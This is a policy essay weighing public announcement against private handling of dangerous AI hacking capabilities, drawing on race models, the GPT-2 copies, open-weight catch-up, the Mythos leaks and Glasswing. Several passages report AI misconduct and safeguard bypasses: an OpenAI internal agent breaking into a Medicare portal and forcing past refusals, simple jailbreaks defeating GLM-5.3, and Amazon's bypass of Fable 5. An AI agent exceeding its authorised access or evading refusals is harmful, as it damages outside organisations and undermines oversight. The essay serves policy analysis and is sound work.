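The best-known argument about pressure comes from a mathematical model in *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), in which teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, µ, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety level wins. The winner's AI works with probability equal to its safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

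A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. When e is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster, and when e is 0, the team does not care who wins. The maximum µ measures how much skill matters. When µ is large, a team gains little by cutting corners.

Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices from which no team would gain by departing alone. With two teams, the winner's safety level, which cannot exceed 1, is:

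- µ/2e if nobody knows any team's capability, including their own
- x/(1 + e) if each team knows only its own capability, x
- Δ/e if both capabilities are public and the leader is ahead by Δ

If two bitter rivals (e = 1) have capabilities of 1.0 and 0.9 and each knows only its own, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. If both numbers become public, the team behind sees that it could win by taking risks and drops all its precautions. To stay ahead, the leader cuts its safety level to 0.1, the size of its lead, and the chance of disaster rises to 90%. With capabilities of 1.4 and 0.4, publicity instead lowers the risk from 30% to zero, because the weaker team cannot win even by abandoning safety, so the leader can take every precaution.

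Averaging over all possible pairs of teams, with µ at 1.5, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What the teams know | Enmity 1 | Enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 25% | 0% |
| Only their own | 50% | 33% |
| Everyone's | 52% | 30% |

Both teams are safest when neither knows its own capability or the other's. But a developer that has tested its model already knows its own capability, so its choice is between the last two rows. Moving from the first of these to the second changes the average risk by only two or three percentage points, raising it between bitter rivals and lowering it between milder ones.

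The model also leaves out much of what people fear from an announcement. It treats capabilities as fixed, so a team that hears about a rival can only take fewer safety precautions. It cannot hire more staff, buy more computers or copy an idea. The disaster in the model is an accident caused by the winner, whereas Anthropic's main worry about Mythos Preview was that other people would use such an AI model for attacks.

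### What changes when luck matters

In that model the team with the highest score always wins. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023), a higher score improves a team's odds but doesn't guarantee victory. A number called decisiveness sets how much a lead improves those odds. At a decisiveness of 6, a team that is 0.1 ahead wins about 65% of the time, and one that is 0.5 ahead wins about 95%.

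The results of Emery-Xu and colleagues approach those of Armstrong and colleagues as decisiveness grows without limit. Both papers find that enmity makes a race more dangerous and that teams take the least risk when they do not know even their own strength.

Studies differ on whether publicity adds to the danger. Emery-Xu and colleagues find, in an example with an enmity of 0.9, that public knowledge is riskier than private knowledge only when decisiveness is above about 6. Below that, a team that is close behind gains less by cutting corners because it may lose anyway, and a team far behind learns that racing is pointless. They conclude that openness helps in new fields, where progress is uncertain, and secrecy helps in well-established fields or the final stages of a race.

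The leading AI developers are hard to place on this scale. Steady gains from more computing power suggest that effort reliably brings progress, which makes a race decisive. But a company that comes second can still sell its model, so it loses far less than a state that comes second in a race for a decisive weapon.

An extension of the model, in which the loser's carelessness can also cause a disaster, fits hacking better, because a criminal needs only one poorly guarded hacking model, whether or not its developer came first. In this version, both sides invest less in safety, whatever they know about each other, because each bears the burden of its own precautions but shares the benefit.

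Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their results with cases from the Cold War. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik publicly in October 1957, when the two sides were nearly level. President Eisenhower had given the American satellite programme low priority but then sped it up, and the United States launched a satellite four months after Sputnik. South Africa assembled its first nuclear weapon in 1979, kept its weapons secret and did not set off a race.

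Soviet boasts about missiles had a different result. Nikita Khrushchev claimed that factories were turning them out like sausages, and American officials, who could not check, believed their country was far behind. By 1961 the United States had 40 long-range missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Emery-Xu and colleagues think credible information might have prevented this build-up. They chose these cases to illustrate the theory, so the cases don't test it. Still, the missile race suggests that an impressive claim nobody can verify may be the worst kind of announcement.

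### Copies of GPT-2

More direct evidence comes from 2019, because some of the people who copied GPT-2 explained what they did. Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Munich, had never used GPT-2's type of network before. Leahy's *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* (2019) describes about 200 hours of work, mostly in April and May, and €600 to €800 spent on cloud services. Google donated the expensive part, a week on a machine more powerful than the one OpenAI had used. Leahy had a model of the same size less than four months after the announcement, but acknowledged in an *Addendum* that it was weaker than the original.

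Two master's students at Brown University, who also had no experience with language models, made another copy of GPT-2 after OpenAI's partial release in August. Google again provided the cloud computing, worth about $50,000 according to Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues in *OpenGPT-2*. The team reused code from Grover, a similar model that researchers in Seattle had built, and reported results close to GPT-2's on most of the datasets they tried.

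The Brown students copied GPT-2 partly because OpenAI had withheld it. They wanted to show that the delay was based on a false belief that the model was hard to reproduce, and they published their copy so that others could use it to detect synthetic text. If OpenAI had said nothing, they would have had no reason to copy the model. But OpenAI had also published a paper describing the model's design, so it is unclear from the copies how much an announcement alone would have helped. Other developers were already building larger models too. OpenAI noted that by August Nvidia had trained one with 8.3 billion parameters, more than five times the size of GPT-2.

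Publicity also gave developers of similar models a reason to hesitate before releasing them. Leahy promised to publish the Munich copy on 1 July unless someone offered a convincing argument against it, and decided not to after discussing it with other researchers. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) reports that the makers of Grover released their model in stages and that Hugging Face kept some of its models private. These developers might have built similar models without OpenAI's example, but they would have had less reason to consider withholding them.

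The announcement attracted some would-be abusers, which is consistent with the argument about attention. Solaiman and colleagues found people discussing misuse on public forums and attributed their interest to media coverage. The discussions had declined by mid-May, and the participants showed little technical understanding. OpenAI could not observe what governments or skilled criminals were doing.

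### OpenAI's plans before April 2026

OpenAI began restricting its most capable hacking tools in 2026, but this may not have been a reaction to Anthropic. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats* shows that the company was already preparing a programme of trusted access for cybersecurity in December 2025, four months before the Mythos announcement. Its models' scores on a set of hacking challenges had risen from 27% in August to 76% in November, and it expected some coming models to reach the "high" level of its safety framework.

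OpenAI's GPT-5.5 appeared in April, the same month as Anthropic's announcement, and UK AISI counted it with Mythos Preview as one of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had seen. Developers need months to train a model of that kind, so OpenAI must have done most of the work without knowing what Anthropic would say. GPT-5.6 followed in the summer and beat Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into attacks. According to SC Media's *More Mythos-like models are coming*, OpenAI reserved its strongest defensive abilities for vetted users. GPT-5.6 came late enough that it could have been a response to Anthropic, but OpenAI was already developing models with strong hacking abilities before the announcement.

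### How soon open-weight models caught up

Models with open weights matter more for this question because their developers cannot control who uses them. In June 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found its hacking skills similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February. Drew Dennison of Semgrep told SC Media in July that no open-weight model was close to Mythos at writing working exploits. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, did better than GLM-5.2 but was still far behind the leading American models.

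The gap on exploits closed quickly after that. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and released the weights at the end of the month, about 20 weeks after the Mythos announcement. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that when Anthropic tested both models on flaws in Chrome, GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests. These researchers work for Anthropic, which sells a restricted competitor, but Z.ai had itself warned about the model's capabilities.

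GLM-5.3 is further behind on a broader measure. Barry combined several tests in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* and found that GLM-5.3 matched the best closed models from six to seven months earlier, which would be before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. GLM-5.3 had therefore caught up at building exploits, but perhaps not at everything else.

Commentators disagree about how much harm followed. Lambert had argued that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos's weights had leaked in April, since little seemed to have changed after GLM-5.3's release. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) revisited that argument a few weeks later, at the end of October, after a run of critical flaws in widely used software that people called Black October. Lambert largely stood by the argument, but was nervous about it and no longer sure that "fine"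 was the right word.

### How Chinese companies responded

Two Chinese companies publicly compared their systems to Mythos. In June the security firm 360 presented Tulongfeng, which combines several AI models to look for flaws, and its founder, Zhou Hongyi, called it China's version of Mythos. CNA's *China's Z.ai says new model nears Anthropic's Mythos 5 in cyber-defence tests* reports that in August Z.ai presented GLM-5.3 as a challenge to restricted access, arguing that small security teams and open-source developers should have such tools too. Z.ai published the model's scores next to those of Mythos 5 and promised free audits for some open-source projects.

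Anthropic may have added to the pressure on rivals by describing the model as part of a contest between countries. Mowshowitz's *Claude Mythos #2* quotes the company's announcement, which called the new hacking abilities another reason for the United States and its allies to keep "a decisive lead" in AI. A Chinese developer or official could read that as a reason to hurry. Anthropic could have left the sentence out without weakening its warning to defenders.

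These responses are the best evidence that the announcement created pressure, and the timing of Z.ai's work fits. The company built GLM-5.3 on the same base model as GLM-5.2 and gave it longer and more varied training tasks, probably in large part after April. But a company may decide to compare its product with a famous rival only when it writes the advertisement. Z.ai sells coding models, and Carlini and colleagues had attributed Anthropic's progress in hacking to general gains in programming and reasoning.

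Z.ai also imitated some of Anthropic's caution. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai delayed releasing the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* adds that vetted security partners took part in the evaluation. Most organisations could not repair much in two weeks, and the safeguards proved easy to bypass.

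### Why the timing does not prove a cause

A rival that catches up after an announcement might have caught up just as soon without it. Before the announcement, UK AISI had already shortened its estimate of how long AI's hacking ability takes to double, from eight months in November 2025 to 4.7 months by February 2026, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*.

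Developers also had several earlier chances to learn that the capability was possible. Anthropic had already credited Opus 4.6 with finding hundreds of unknown flaws. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* notes that Aisle had been hunting for flaws with AI since mid-2025 and had reported 15 in OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the internet's traffic. Anthropic's April announcement mainly added the news that one model could build sophisticated exploits reliably and on its own.

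A better test is whether open-weight developers caught up faster after April than before. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that open-weight models released from January to September 2025 were 6 to 10 months behind the best closed ones, and that the gap had narrowed to 4 to 7 months by the summer of 2026. But the narrowing began too early for the announcement to explain it. On short hacking tasks, DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched a model released in November 2025, only five months earlier. V4-Pro must therefore have come out around April, when its developers had almost no time to respond to Anthropic.

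GLM-5.3 took under five months to match Mythos Preview on exploits, and Barry's broader measure puts the gap at six to seven months. Both figures fall within the range that UK AISI had already found. A large speed-up should have pushed the gap below that range, so the announcement probably did not cause one. These estimates are too rough to show a speed-up of a few weeks.

The evidence also doesn't suggest that rivals learned much about method from the announcement, since Anthropic had kept its training advances secret. Restricting access also prevents distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on a stronger model's answers. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggested that distillation might explain why Kimi K3 was so weak at exploits. If so, a developer can slow its imitators by restricting who can use its model, even if it announces the model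 publicly.

### Szilard, Flyorov and the silence about fission

Scientists faced the same problem with nuclear fission. In January 1939 two German chemists, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, published evidence that uranium atoms could split. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist in New York, had realised in 1933 that a chain reaction could release enormous energy. It would only work if each splitting atom released more than one neutron, a particle that can split further atoms. In February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie, whose team in Paris was looking for these neutrons, and asked him to consider keeping the results private. He also persuaded Enrico Fermi and other physicists in the United States to hold back their papers.

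Szilard's campaign failed within weeks. Joliot-Curie's team published in March, declined Szilard's request, and published a more precise result in April. The Americans then published too. Also in April, German scientists told their government that uranium might make a powerful explosive. Private restraint depended on every leading group agreeing, and one refusal removed the others' reason to stay silent.

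The war made secrecy easier. In 1940 the physicist Gregory Breit arranged for American journals to send papers on uranium to a committee, which could hold them back. Szilard had also persuaded Fermi not to publish a measurement showing that pure graphite would work in a reactor. German physicists measured a less suitable sample, judged graphite unusable and relied on scarce heavy water, although historians dispute how much this delayed them. The physicists in America were withholding a method from rivals who already knew the goal.

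But the halt in publication was itself a clue. In 1940 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov and his colleague Konstantin Petrzhak had reported that uranium sometimes splits spontaneously. Early in 1942, while serving in the air force, Flyorov searched Western journals in a university library in Voronezh for reactions to the discovery. He found none, and saw that the leading American nuclear physicists had stopped publishing on fission. He concluded that they were working on a bomb, and in April he wrote to Stalin urging a Soviet project.

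The Soviet government ordered new work on uranium that September, after Flyorov's letter. But spies had been sending Moscow reports on the British project since 1941, so the letter may have made little difference. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite an estimate that spying saved the Soviet programme a year or two.

Flyorov could learn from the silence because physicists normally published everything. If an AI company rarely explains its training methods, rivals learn nothing when it stays silent about them. But if it publishes a system card for every new model and then stops for months, rivals may wonder what it has built.

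Fear of a rival's hidden progress can also drive a race, as strongly as a rival's public success can. Secrecy kept the Americans from learning how far behind Germany was in developing an atomic bomb. Einstein, who had urged President Roosevelt to act, later said that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known the Germans would fail.

### An illustrative break-even calculation

An announcement can be worthwhile even if it speeds up a rival, as long as defenders gain more than they lose. The figures below are invented to illustrate the trade-off, except for the 20 weeks, which is roughly how long GLM-5.3 took to follow Mythos Preview.

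Imagine 1,000 organisations with flaws that the new model can exploit. Under private handling, 10 of them finish their repairs each week, so 200 are safe when a rival releases an equally capable model without effective safeguards after 20 weeks. If an announcement raised the pace by 25%, to 12.5 a week, 200 would be safe after 16 weeks. Defenders would then be worse off on the day of the rival's release only if the announcement had brought it forward by more than four weeks. In general, if the rival needs T weeks without an announcement and the announcement raises the pace of repair by a fraction g, defenders break even when the release comes forward by T × g/(1 + g) weeks.

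That comparison overstates the benefit of the announcement, because an earlier release also gives attackers more time. If attackers can use the rival's model until week 46 and nobody makes further repairs after its release, private handling leaves 800 organisations exposed for 26 weeks, a total of 20,800 organisation-weeks. With the announcement, a release only 1.2 weeks earlier would leave about 765 organisations exposed for 27.2 weeks, which gives the same total.

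| Rise in the pace of repair | Speed-up that leaves equally many organisations safe on release day | Speed-up that leaves total exposure equal |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.8 weeks | 0.5 weeks |
| 25% | 4 weeks | 1.2 weeks |
| 50% | 6.7 weeks | 2.3 weeks |
| 100% | 10 weeks | 4.3 weeks |

Real organisations would keep making repairs after the rival's release, and an attack would harm some more than others. A developer would have to replace the invented figures with its own estimates. The rival's speed-up would be especially hard to estimate, because every break-even point in the table is shorter than the three-month spread in UK AISI's latest estimate of the open-weight gap. The Mythos announcement could therefore have sped up rivals enough to cancel its benefit to defenders without anyone being able to detect it in the published measurements.

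## Whether private handling stays private and can be checked

The break-even calculation assumes that a rival learns nothing under private handling and works at its normal pace. If the secret leaks early, the rival may hurry while most defenders still have no instructions. Suppose a leak brings the rival's release forward from week 20 to week 18 and organisations still finish 10 repairs a week. Then 820 organisations remain exposed for 28 weeks, a total of 22,960 organisation-weeks. An announcement that brought the release forward by the same two weeks but sped up repairs by 25% would leave a total of 21,700, and private handling without a leak would leave 20,800. With these invented figures, private handling leads to less exposure than an announcement only if the secret holds.

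Private handling also depends on the few people who know about the model. They have to warn defenders in time and keep the model under control while nobody outside is watching, and any officials they tell have to use the information sensibly. Events in 2026 tested all of this, though mostly with models the public already knew about.

### The March leak and the April access report

On 26 March 2026, twelve days before the Mythos announcement, Fortune revealed that Anthropic had accidentally left a draft of the announcement where outsiders could read it. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities*, quoted the draft's description of the model as "currently far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities". Anthropic had also written that it expected a wave of models that could exploit flaws much faster than defenders could respond.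 After Fortune alerted the company, it closed off access to the material, blamed human error and confirmed that some customers were already trying the model. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic left details of an unreleased model*, reported the company's defence that the files were early drafts and did not involve customer data, AI systems or security architecture.

Staff had been using the model for about a month by then, and outside testers and customers also knew of it. Although a fairly large number of people knew, nobody seems to have betrayed the secret. The leak came from a mistake with a file, which a need-to-know list would not have prevented because such a list guards against people talking.

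On 21 April, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using Mythos itself since 7 April, the day Anthropic announced it. Screenshots and a live demonstration supported the account, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Kachwala (2026), in *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports*, added that the group had not used the model for cybersecurity and that Anthropic said it was investigating.

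David Lindner, the security chief of the software firm Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*, that the leak "was bound to happen" because thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access. Even if each of 2,000 people had a 99.9% chance of never letting an outsider in, independently of the others, the chance that none of them did would be only about 14%. Lindner also concluded that China must already have breached the model, but the forum group's success is not evidence of that.

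Supporters of private handling can reply that Anthropic did not follow the strict version of it. The company wrote the leaked draft because it intended to publish, and a company that planned to stay silent would have had no launch material to leak. The forum group gained access on the day of the announcement, which fits the complaint that the publicity amounted to a challenge. Neither report describes a leak of the unrepaired software flaws, which attackers could have used most directly. These are good answers if only a few dozen people share the secret, but a developer that tells so few people gives up most of the repairs that a programme like Glasswing makes possible.

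### Why a leaked secret can look worse than an announcement

A developer that announces a danger can choose the date and publish its evidence and advice at the same time. After a leak, the public hears about the danger first. When a leak in March revealed that Anthropic considered its new model a serious risk to computer security, readers had to wait twelve days for the test results and the advice to defenders. Attackers could learn from the leak alone that the capability was possible.

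After a leak, people may also ask why the company kept quiet, what else it is hiding, and whether it can protect a dangerous model when it failed to protect its own drafts. Anthropic's leak did the company fairly little damage, partly because the draft showed that it planned to give defenders a head start. A decision to tell nobody would have been much harder to explain.

Security companies' shares fell after both the leak and the announcement, so investors did not clearly treat the leak as worse. But they were judging the security industry's prospects, not Anthropic's honesty. The Australian government's response to a late warning from OpenAI is better evidence of how people react to a company that has kept something from them.

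### OpenAI's late warning to Australia

On 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI was using the agent internally to research medical spending, without the usual safeguards of its public models. The agent reached some non-public files, including aggregate statistics and internal file names, but OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patient records. Although this was an incident rather than a capability that testers had found in a new model, it is relevant because for several weeks only OpenAI knew of a danger that someone else had to fix.

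Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents tabled in the Australian parliament to trace the delay in reporting the breach. OpenAI's security team found the breach while reviewing billions of agent runs and had recorded it by 12 August. The company emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, on 10 September, at least 29 days after recording the breach and almost 12 weeks after it occurred. The email went to an address for tip-offs from the public, and staff first noticed it almost 36 hours later. The prime minister's office did not hear of the breach until nine days after the email arrived.

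Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles called the impact of the breach "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese still complained publicly that OpenAI had taken "way too long" to tell the government and had done so in an unacceptable way. OpenAI said it had spent the time "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*.

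Six days after the email, OpenAI published a framework for reporting its models' misconduct, along with six cases, but left out the Medicare breach. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* reports that the framework puts cases affecting outsiders on a "Slow Track" for security reasons. According to the same article, Albanese said Sam Altman admitted that the company's protocols "were not up to scratch here". SiliconANGLE reported that OpenAI had acknowledged that neither it nor the industry had a standard for reporting misconduct that appears in training and testing.

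A supporter of private handling would say that OpenAI was right to warn the government privately but did it badly. A public announcement in August would have pointed attackers to an unrepaired flaw in a government system. Government staff worried in September that OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready. Some checking was also reasonable, since the inbox attracted hoaxes and a false alarm would have wasted the agency's time. But OpenAI could have made a preliminary call in August and let Services Australia decide whether to take the portal offline while the checking continued. A deadline and a named contact would have solved most of the problem without publicity.

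That remedy is harder to apply to a dangerous capability. A breach has a date and a victim, so parliament could later measure how long OpenAI had waited. When a developer finds that a model can attack many kinds of software, there may be nobody in particular to notify, and outsiders may never learn when the developer found out.

### What Glasswing partners could tell others

Even defenders who receive a private warning may be unable to pass it on. When Project Glasswing began, the partners' agreements with Anthropic contained confidentiality terms. Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman, objected that these terms prevented partners from warning anyone else about critical flaws. In a letter to Anthropic, included in his office's *Gottheimer Praises Anthropic for Taking Action After Addressing His Concerns* (2026), he argued that a large hospital or utility with access to Mythos, for example,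 should be able to tell smaller organisations that rely on similar software what the model had found.

Anthropic loosened the terms in May, about five weeks after the launch. *Anthropic to let partners share Mythos cybersecurity findings with others* (Babu, 2026) reported that partners could now generally say they belonged to the programme and share findings, tools and code with other companies, regulators, software maintainers, journalists or the public. They still had to follow responsible disclosure norms, so they could not simply publish an unrepaired flaw. Tech Brew's *Mythos was built behind closed doors. Now everyone's on notice* pointed out that more disclosures would trigger more 90-day deadlines, and that organisations might struggle to repair everything in time.

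Anthropic denied that there had ever been a specific Glasswing non-disclosure agreement. It said partners had asked for confidentiality because they were about to share sensitive findings and feared that attackers would target them. That fear was sensible, since a company that admits it is repairing its software reveals to attackers that the software still has flaws. Without some promise of secrecy, several partners might have refused to take part or withheld their worst findings.

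But terms that protect the first organisations told can leave the rest exposed. A small hospital could have spent those five weeks running software that a partner already knew was faulty. Gottheimer could complain about this because Anthropic had announced the programme. Pressure also came from financial regulators, who had been asking in private for wider sharing.

### How a private report led to a worldwide shutdown

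Soon after Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June, Amazon researchers found a way round some of its safeguards and told the company. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding on 11 June in a call with White House officials about another subject. They encouraged Jassy to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy did so the same day, but stressed that other companies' models were worrying too. At least five other companies also called officials, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

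The next day the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take the models down. When the company did not, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent a directive that required government approval before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5 in the United States or abroad. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. on 12 June it had shut down both models for everyone. The government let a group of American organisations resume using Mythos 5 on 26 June and revoked the directive on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the following day.

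The two sides disagreed about how serious the weakness was. Anthropic reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that Amazon's method had led the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Less capable models could find the same flaws, and every model Anthropic tested, including its own small Haiku 4.5, could write the same code. Katie Moussouris, head of the security firm Luta Security, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request and told Axios that the researchers had asked questions any defender might ask. But a person familiar with the government's thinking complained of a "lack of seriousness" and said there would have been no order if Anthropic had fixed the problem or paused access.

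Officials may also have had other reasons. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) mentions reported concerns about unauthorised Chinese access. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the government had approved a list of 111 organisations, many of them overseas, to receive Mythos, and that Anthropic then added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of links to China. A source close to Anthropic said Anthropic quickly cut off a telecommunications company when the government asked. The National Security Agency was reportedly pressing for emergency controls before Fable 5 came out.

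The public could not tell which of these reasons was decisive. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* noted that the government had published neither the order nor its reasons, and inferred that the legal basis was most likely a 2018 export law that lets the Commerce Department privately tell a company it needs a licence. Officials had previously used this power mainly against particular buyers of computer chips and chipmaking equipment, not to bar every foreign national from a product.

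Supporters of private handling can still defend parts of the episode. Amazon did not publish its method, so attackers could not copy it, and the government acted within a day of hearing about it. Engineers then resolved the problem in under three weeks. Anthropic trained a filter that blocks the method in more than 99% of cases, although it interrupts more harmless programming work. CAISI examined the old and new safeguards and agreed with Anthropic that both were extremely strong. The government could have asked CAISI to do this before issuing the order.

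No agreed scale existed for judging such a weakness, so Anthropic began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score a method of bypassing safeguards on four points:

- how far it takes a user beyond existing tools
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how little effort it takes to turn into a real attack
- how easily other people could obtain it

Amazon's method would score low on the first point if Anthropic's tests were right. The scale would not bind officials, but it would give a developer and a government something to discuss other than each other's motives. Anthropic also promised to notify officials of significant bypasses, so the next report would depend less on a chance remark in a phone call.

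Some critics blamed Anthropic's public warnings for the government's reaction. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, quoted the security researcher Peter Girnus, who said a company that calls its product a munition in every press release will eventually find a government that believes it. Albergotti (2026), in *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos*, likewise thought Anthropic would have to take some responsibility if officials had overreacted. If these critics are right, officials might have reacted more calmly had Anthropic said less in April, though Anthropic had already briefed them privately on the danger.

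### Testers who need an invitation

A developer can keep a finding from the public and still have outsiders check it, but in Britain the developer decides whether the government's testers see a model. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners on 1 September 2026 without first giving it to UK AISI, according to a Financial Times report summarised in TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. This was reportedly the first time a developer had withheld a major model from the institute before launch. Comparable American organisations did receive it. Anthropic gave no public explanation, and British officials feared that American companies were becoming protectionist.

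The British government told ITPro that the institute was still working closely with Anthropic and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release the previous week (ITPro, *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*). But on 25 September, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) relayed reports that the institute would not receive new models from either company. This was Anthropic's second reported refusal within a month.

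Anthropic's defenders can point out that American testers examined Mythos 5.1, and that one competent government body may be enough to confirm a finding. Giving a model to fewer governments also reduces the risk of theft. Neither report shows that the British institute has lost access permanently. But Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher quoted by TNW, thought the institute had more capacity than its American counterpart. British hospitals and banks also face attacks made with American models, and without access, their government would have to rely on whatever the Americans chose to share. The campaigner Ed Newton-Rex concluded that a body that relies on volunteers "has no teeth" and that governments should make independent testing compulsory.

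### Models in use that the public cannot see

Mills reported on 24 November 2026 that staff had fears about unreleased models, and these fears suggest that the most capable models may never go on sale. One researcher expected systems smarter than people to "be able to trick us successfully". Some insiders thought the companies could solve the problem of control, while others wanted them to stop training new models. Several employees said executives no longer grasped how severe the risks were, and some feared profit would come before safety.

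The companies were already using such models for serious work. For example, an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics. Companies can therefore benefit from a withheld model even if they never sell it, and competition may push them to use it more widely internally.

Anthropic warned that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. It also told Mills that its responsibility began in training and covered its own use of its models, and that it might slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage. OpenAI pointed to new safety requirements that could delay releases. The Medicare breach supports Anthropic's warning, because the agent that broke into the portal was internal. A model that can reach the internet can harm people outside the company even if only employees can give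 it instructions.

A defender of internal use could answer that a company can cut off an internal model immediately and study its faults before anyone sells something similar. Mills's sources may also be atypical, because worried people may be more willing than satisfied colleagues to speak to a reporter. Outsiders cannot settle the question without access to the information the companies have.

After Anthropic's models misbehaved in three incidents, the company assured Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the behaviour. Casar replied that nobody outside Anthropic could evaluate this claim while the company withheld the logs, the records of what the models had done. Anthropic could reasonably hesitate to publish the logs, since they might contain attack methods or other organisations' secrets. It could instead let an independent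 evaluator read them in confidence and publish a verdict, though readers would then have to trust the evaluator.

Researchers who study internal deployment have proposed several kinds of check, and the Medicare breach shows how they differ. A regulator receiving the kind of report that Charnock and colleagues propose would not have learned of the breach in July, because OpenAI had apparently not found it yet. The outside researchers in Kokotajlo's plan might have discovered that the agent tended to force its way past a refusal, but not that it had already done so in Australia. A confidential team of embedded evaluators with access to the records of the agents' work could have found the breach, but only by searching as widely as OpenAI did.

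All three checks depend on the company telling the truth about which models it is running. Access to its records of computing use would help, because a large unreported model would still use a lot of computing power.

### Power in the hands of those who know

Even if nothing leaked, the warnings arrived on time and the model behaved as intended, a few companies and officials would still control an ability that everyone else lacks. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026), an essay from an American foreign-policy institute, argues that restricted releases and export controls concentrate power without removing the weaknesses that attackers exploit, and that they divert money and attention from faster repairs and stronger systems. The essay contrasts the government's new interest in controlling models with a proposal to cut its cybersecurity agency's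 budget by $700 million.

The essay gives two examples of what users lose. When Fable 5 launched, a weaker model answered any request that seemed aimed at copying Fable 5's abilities. Anthropic did not tell users when this happened, although it disclosed such switches for other subjects. Researchers protested, and Anthropic apologised and made the switch visible two days later. Foreign governments and companies then learned from the June directive that Washington could cut off their access to American models overnight, and the essay predicts that some will turn to Chinese models instead.

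These are mainly objections to restricting access, and a public announcement would not have resolved them. But silence makes it harder for people to contest the restrictions. Researchers could protest against the hidden switch only after they learned of it, and foreign customers could start looking for other suppliers only because they noticed the shutdown. If a developer told only its own government about a new model, people elsewhere would not know that they depended on a decision made in Washington.

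Defenders of restriction reply that wide access also helps criminals, and that nobody can secure old hospital and factory systems in a few weeks. The Stimson essay concedes that temporary restriction may have been right for Mythos as the first model of its kind. The concentration was also brief in that case, because GLM-5.3, a downloadable model with similar skill at building exploits, came out within five months. A company's advantage could last much longer if it used a concealed model to build a stronger one and kept the new model secret too.
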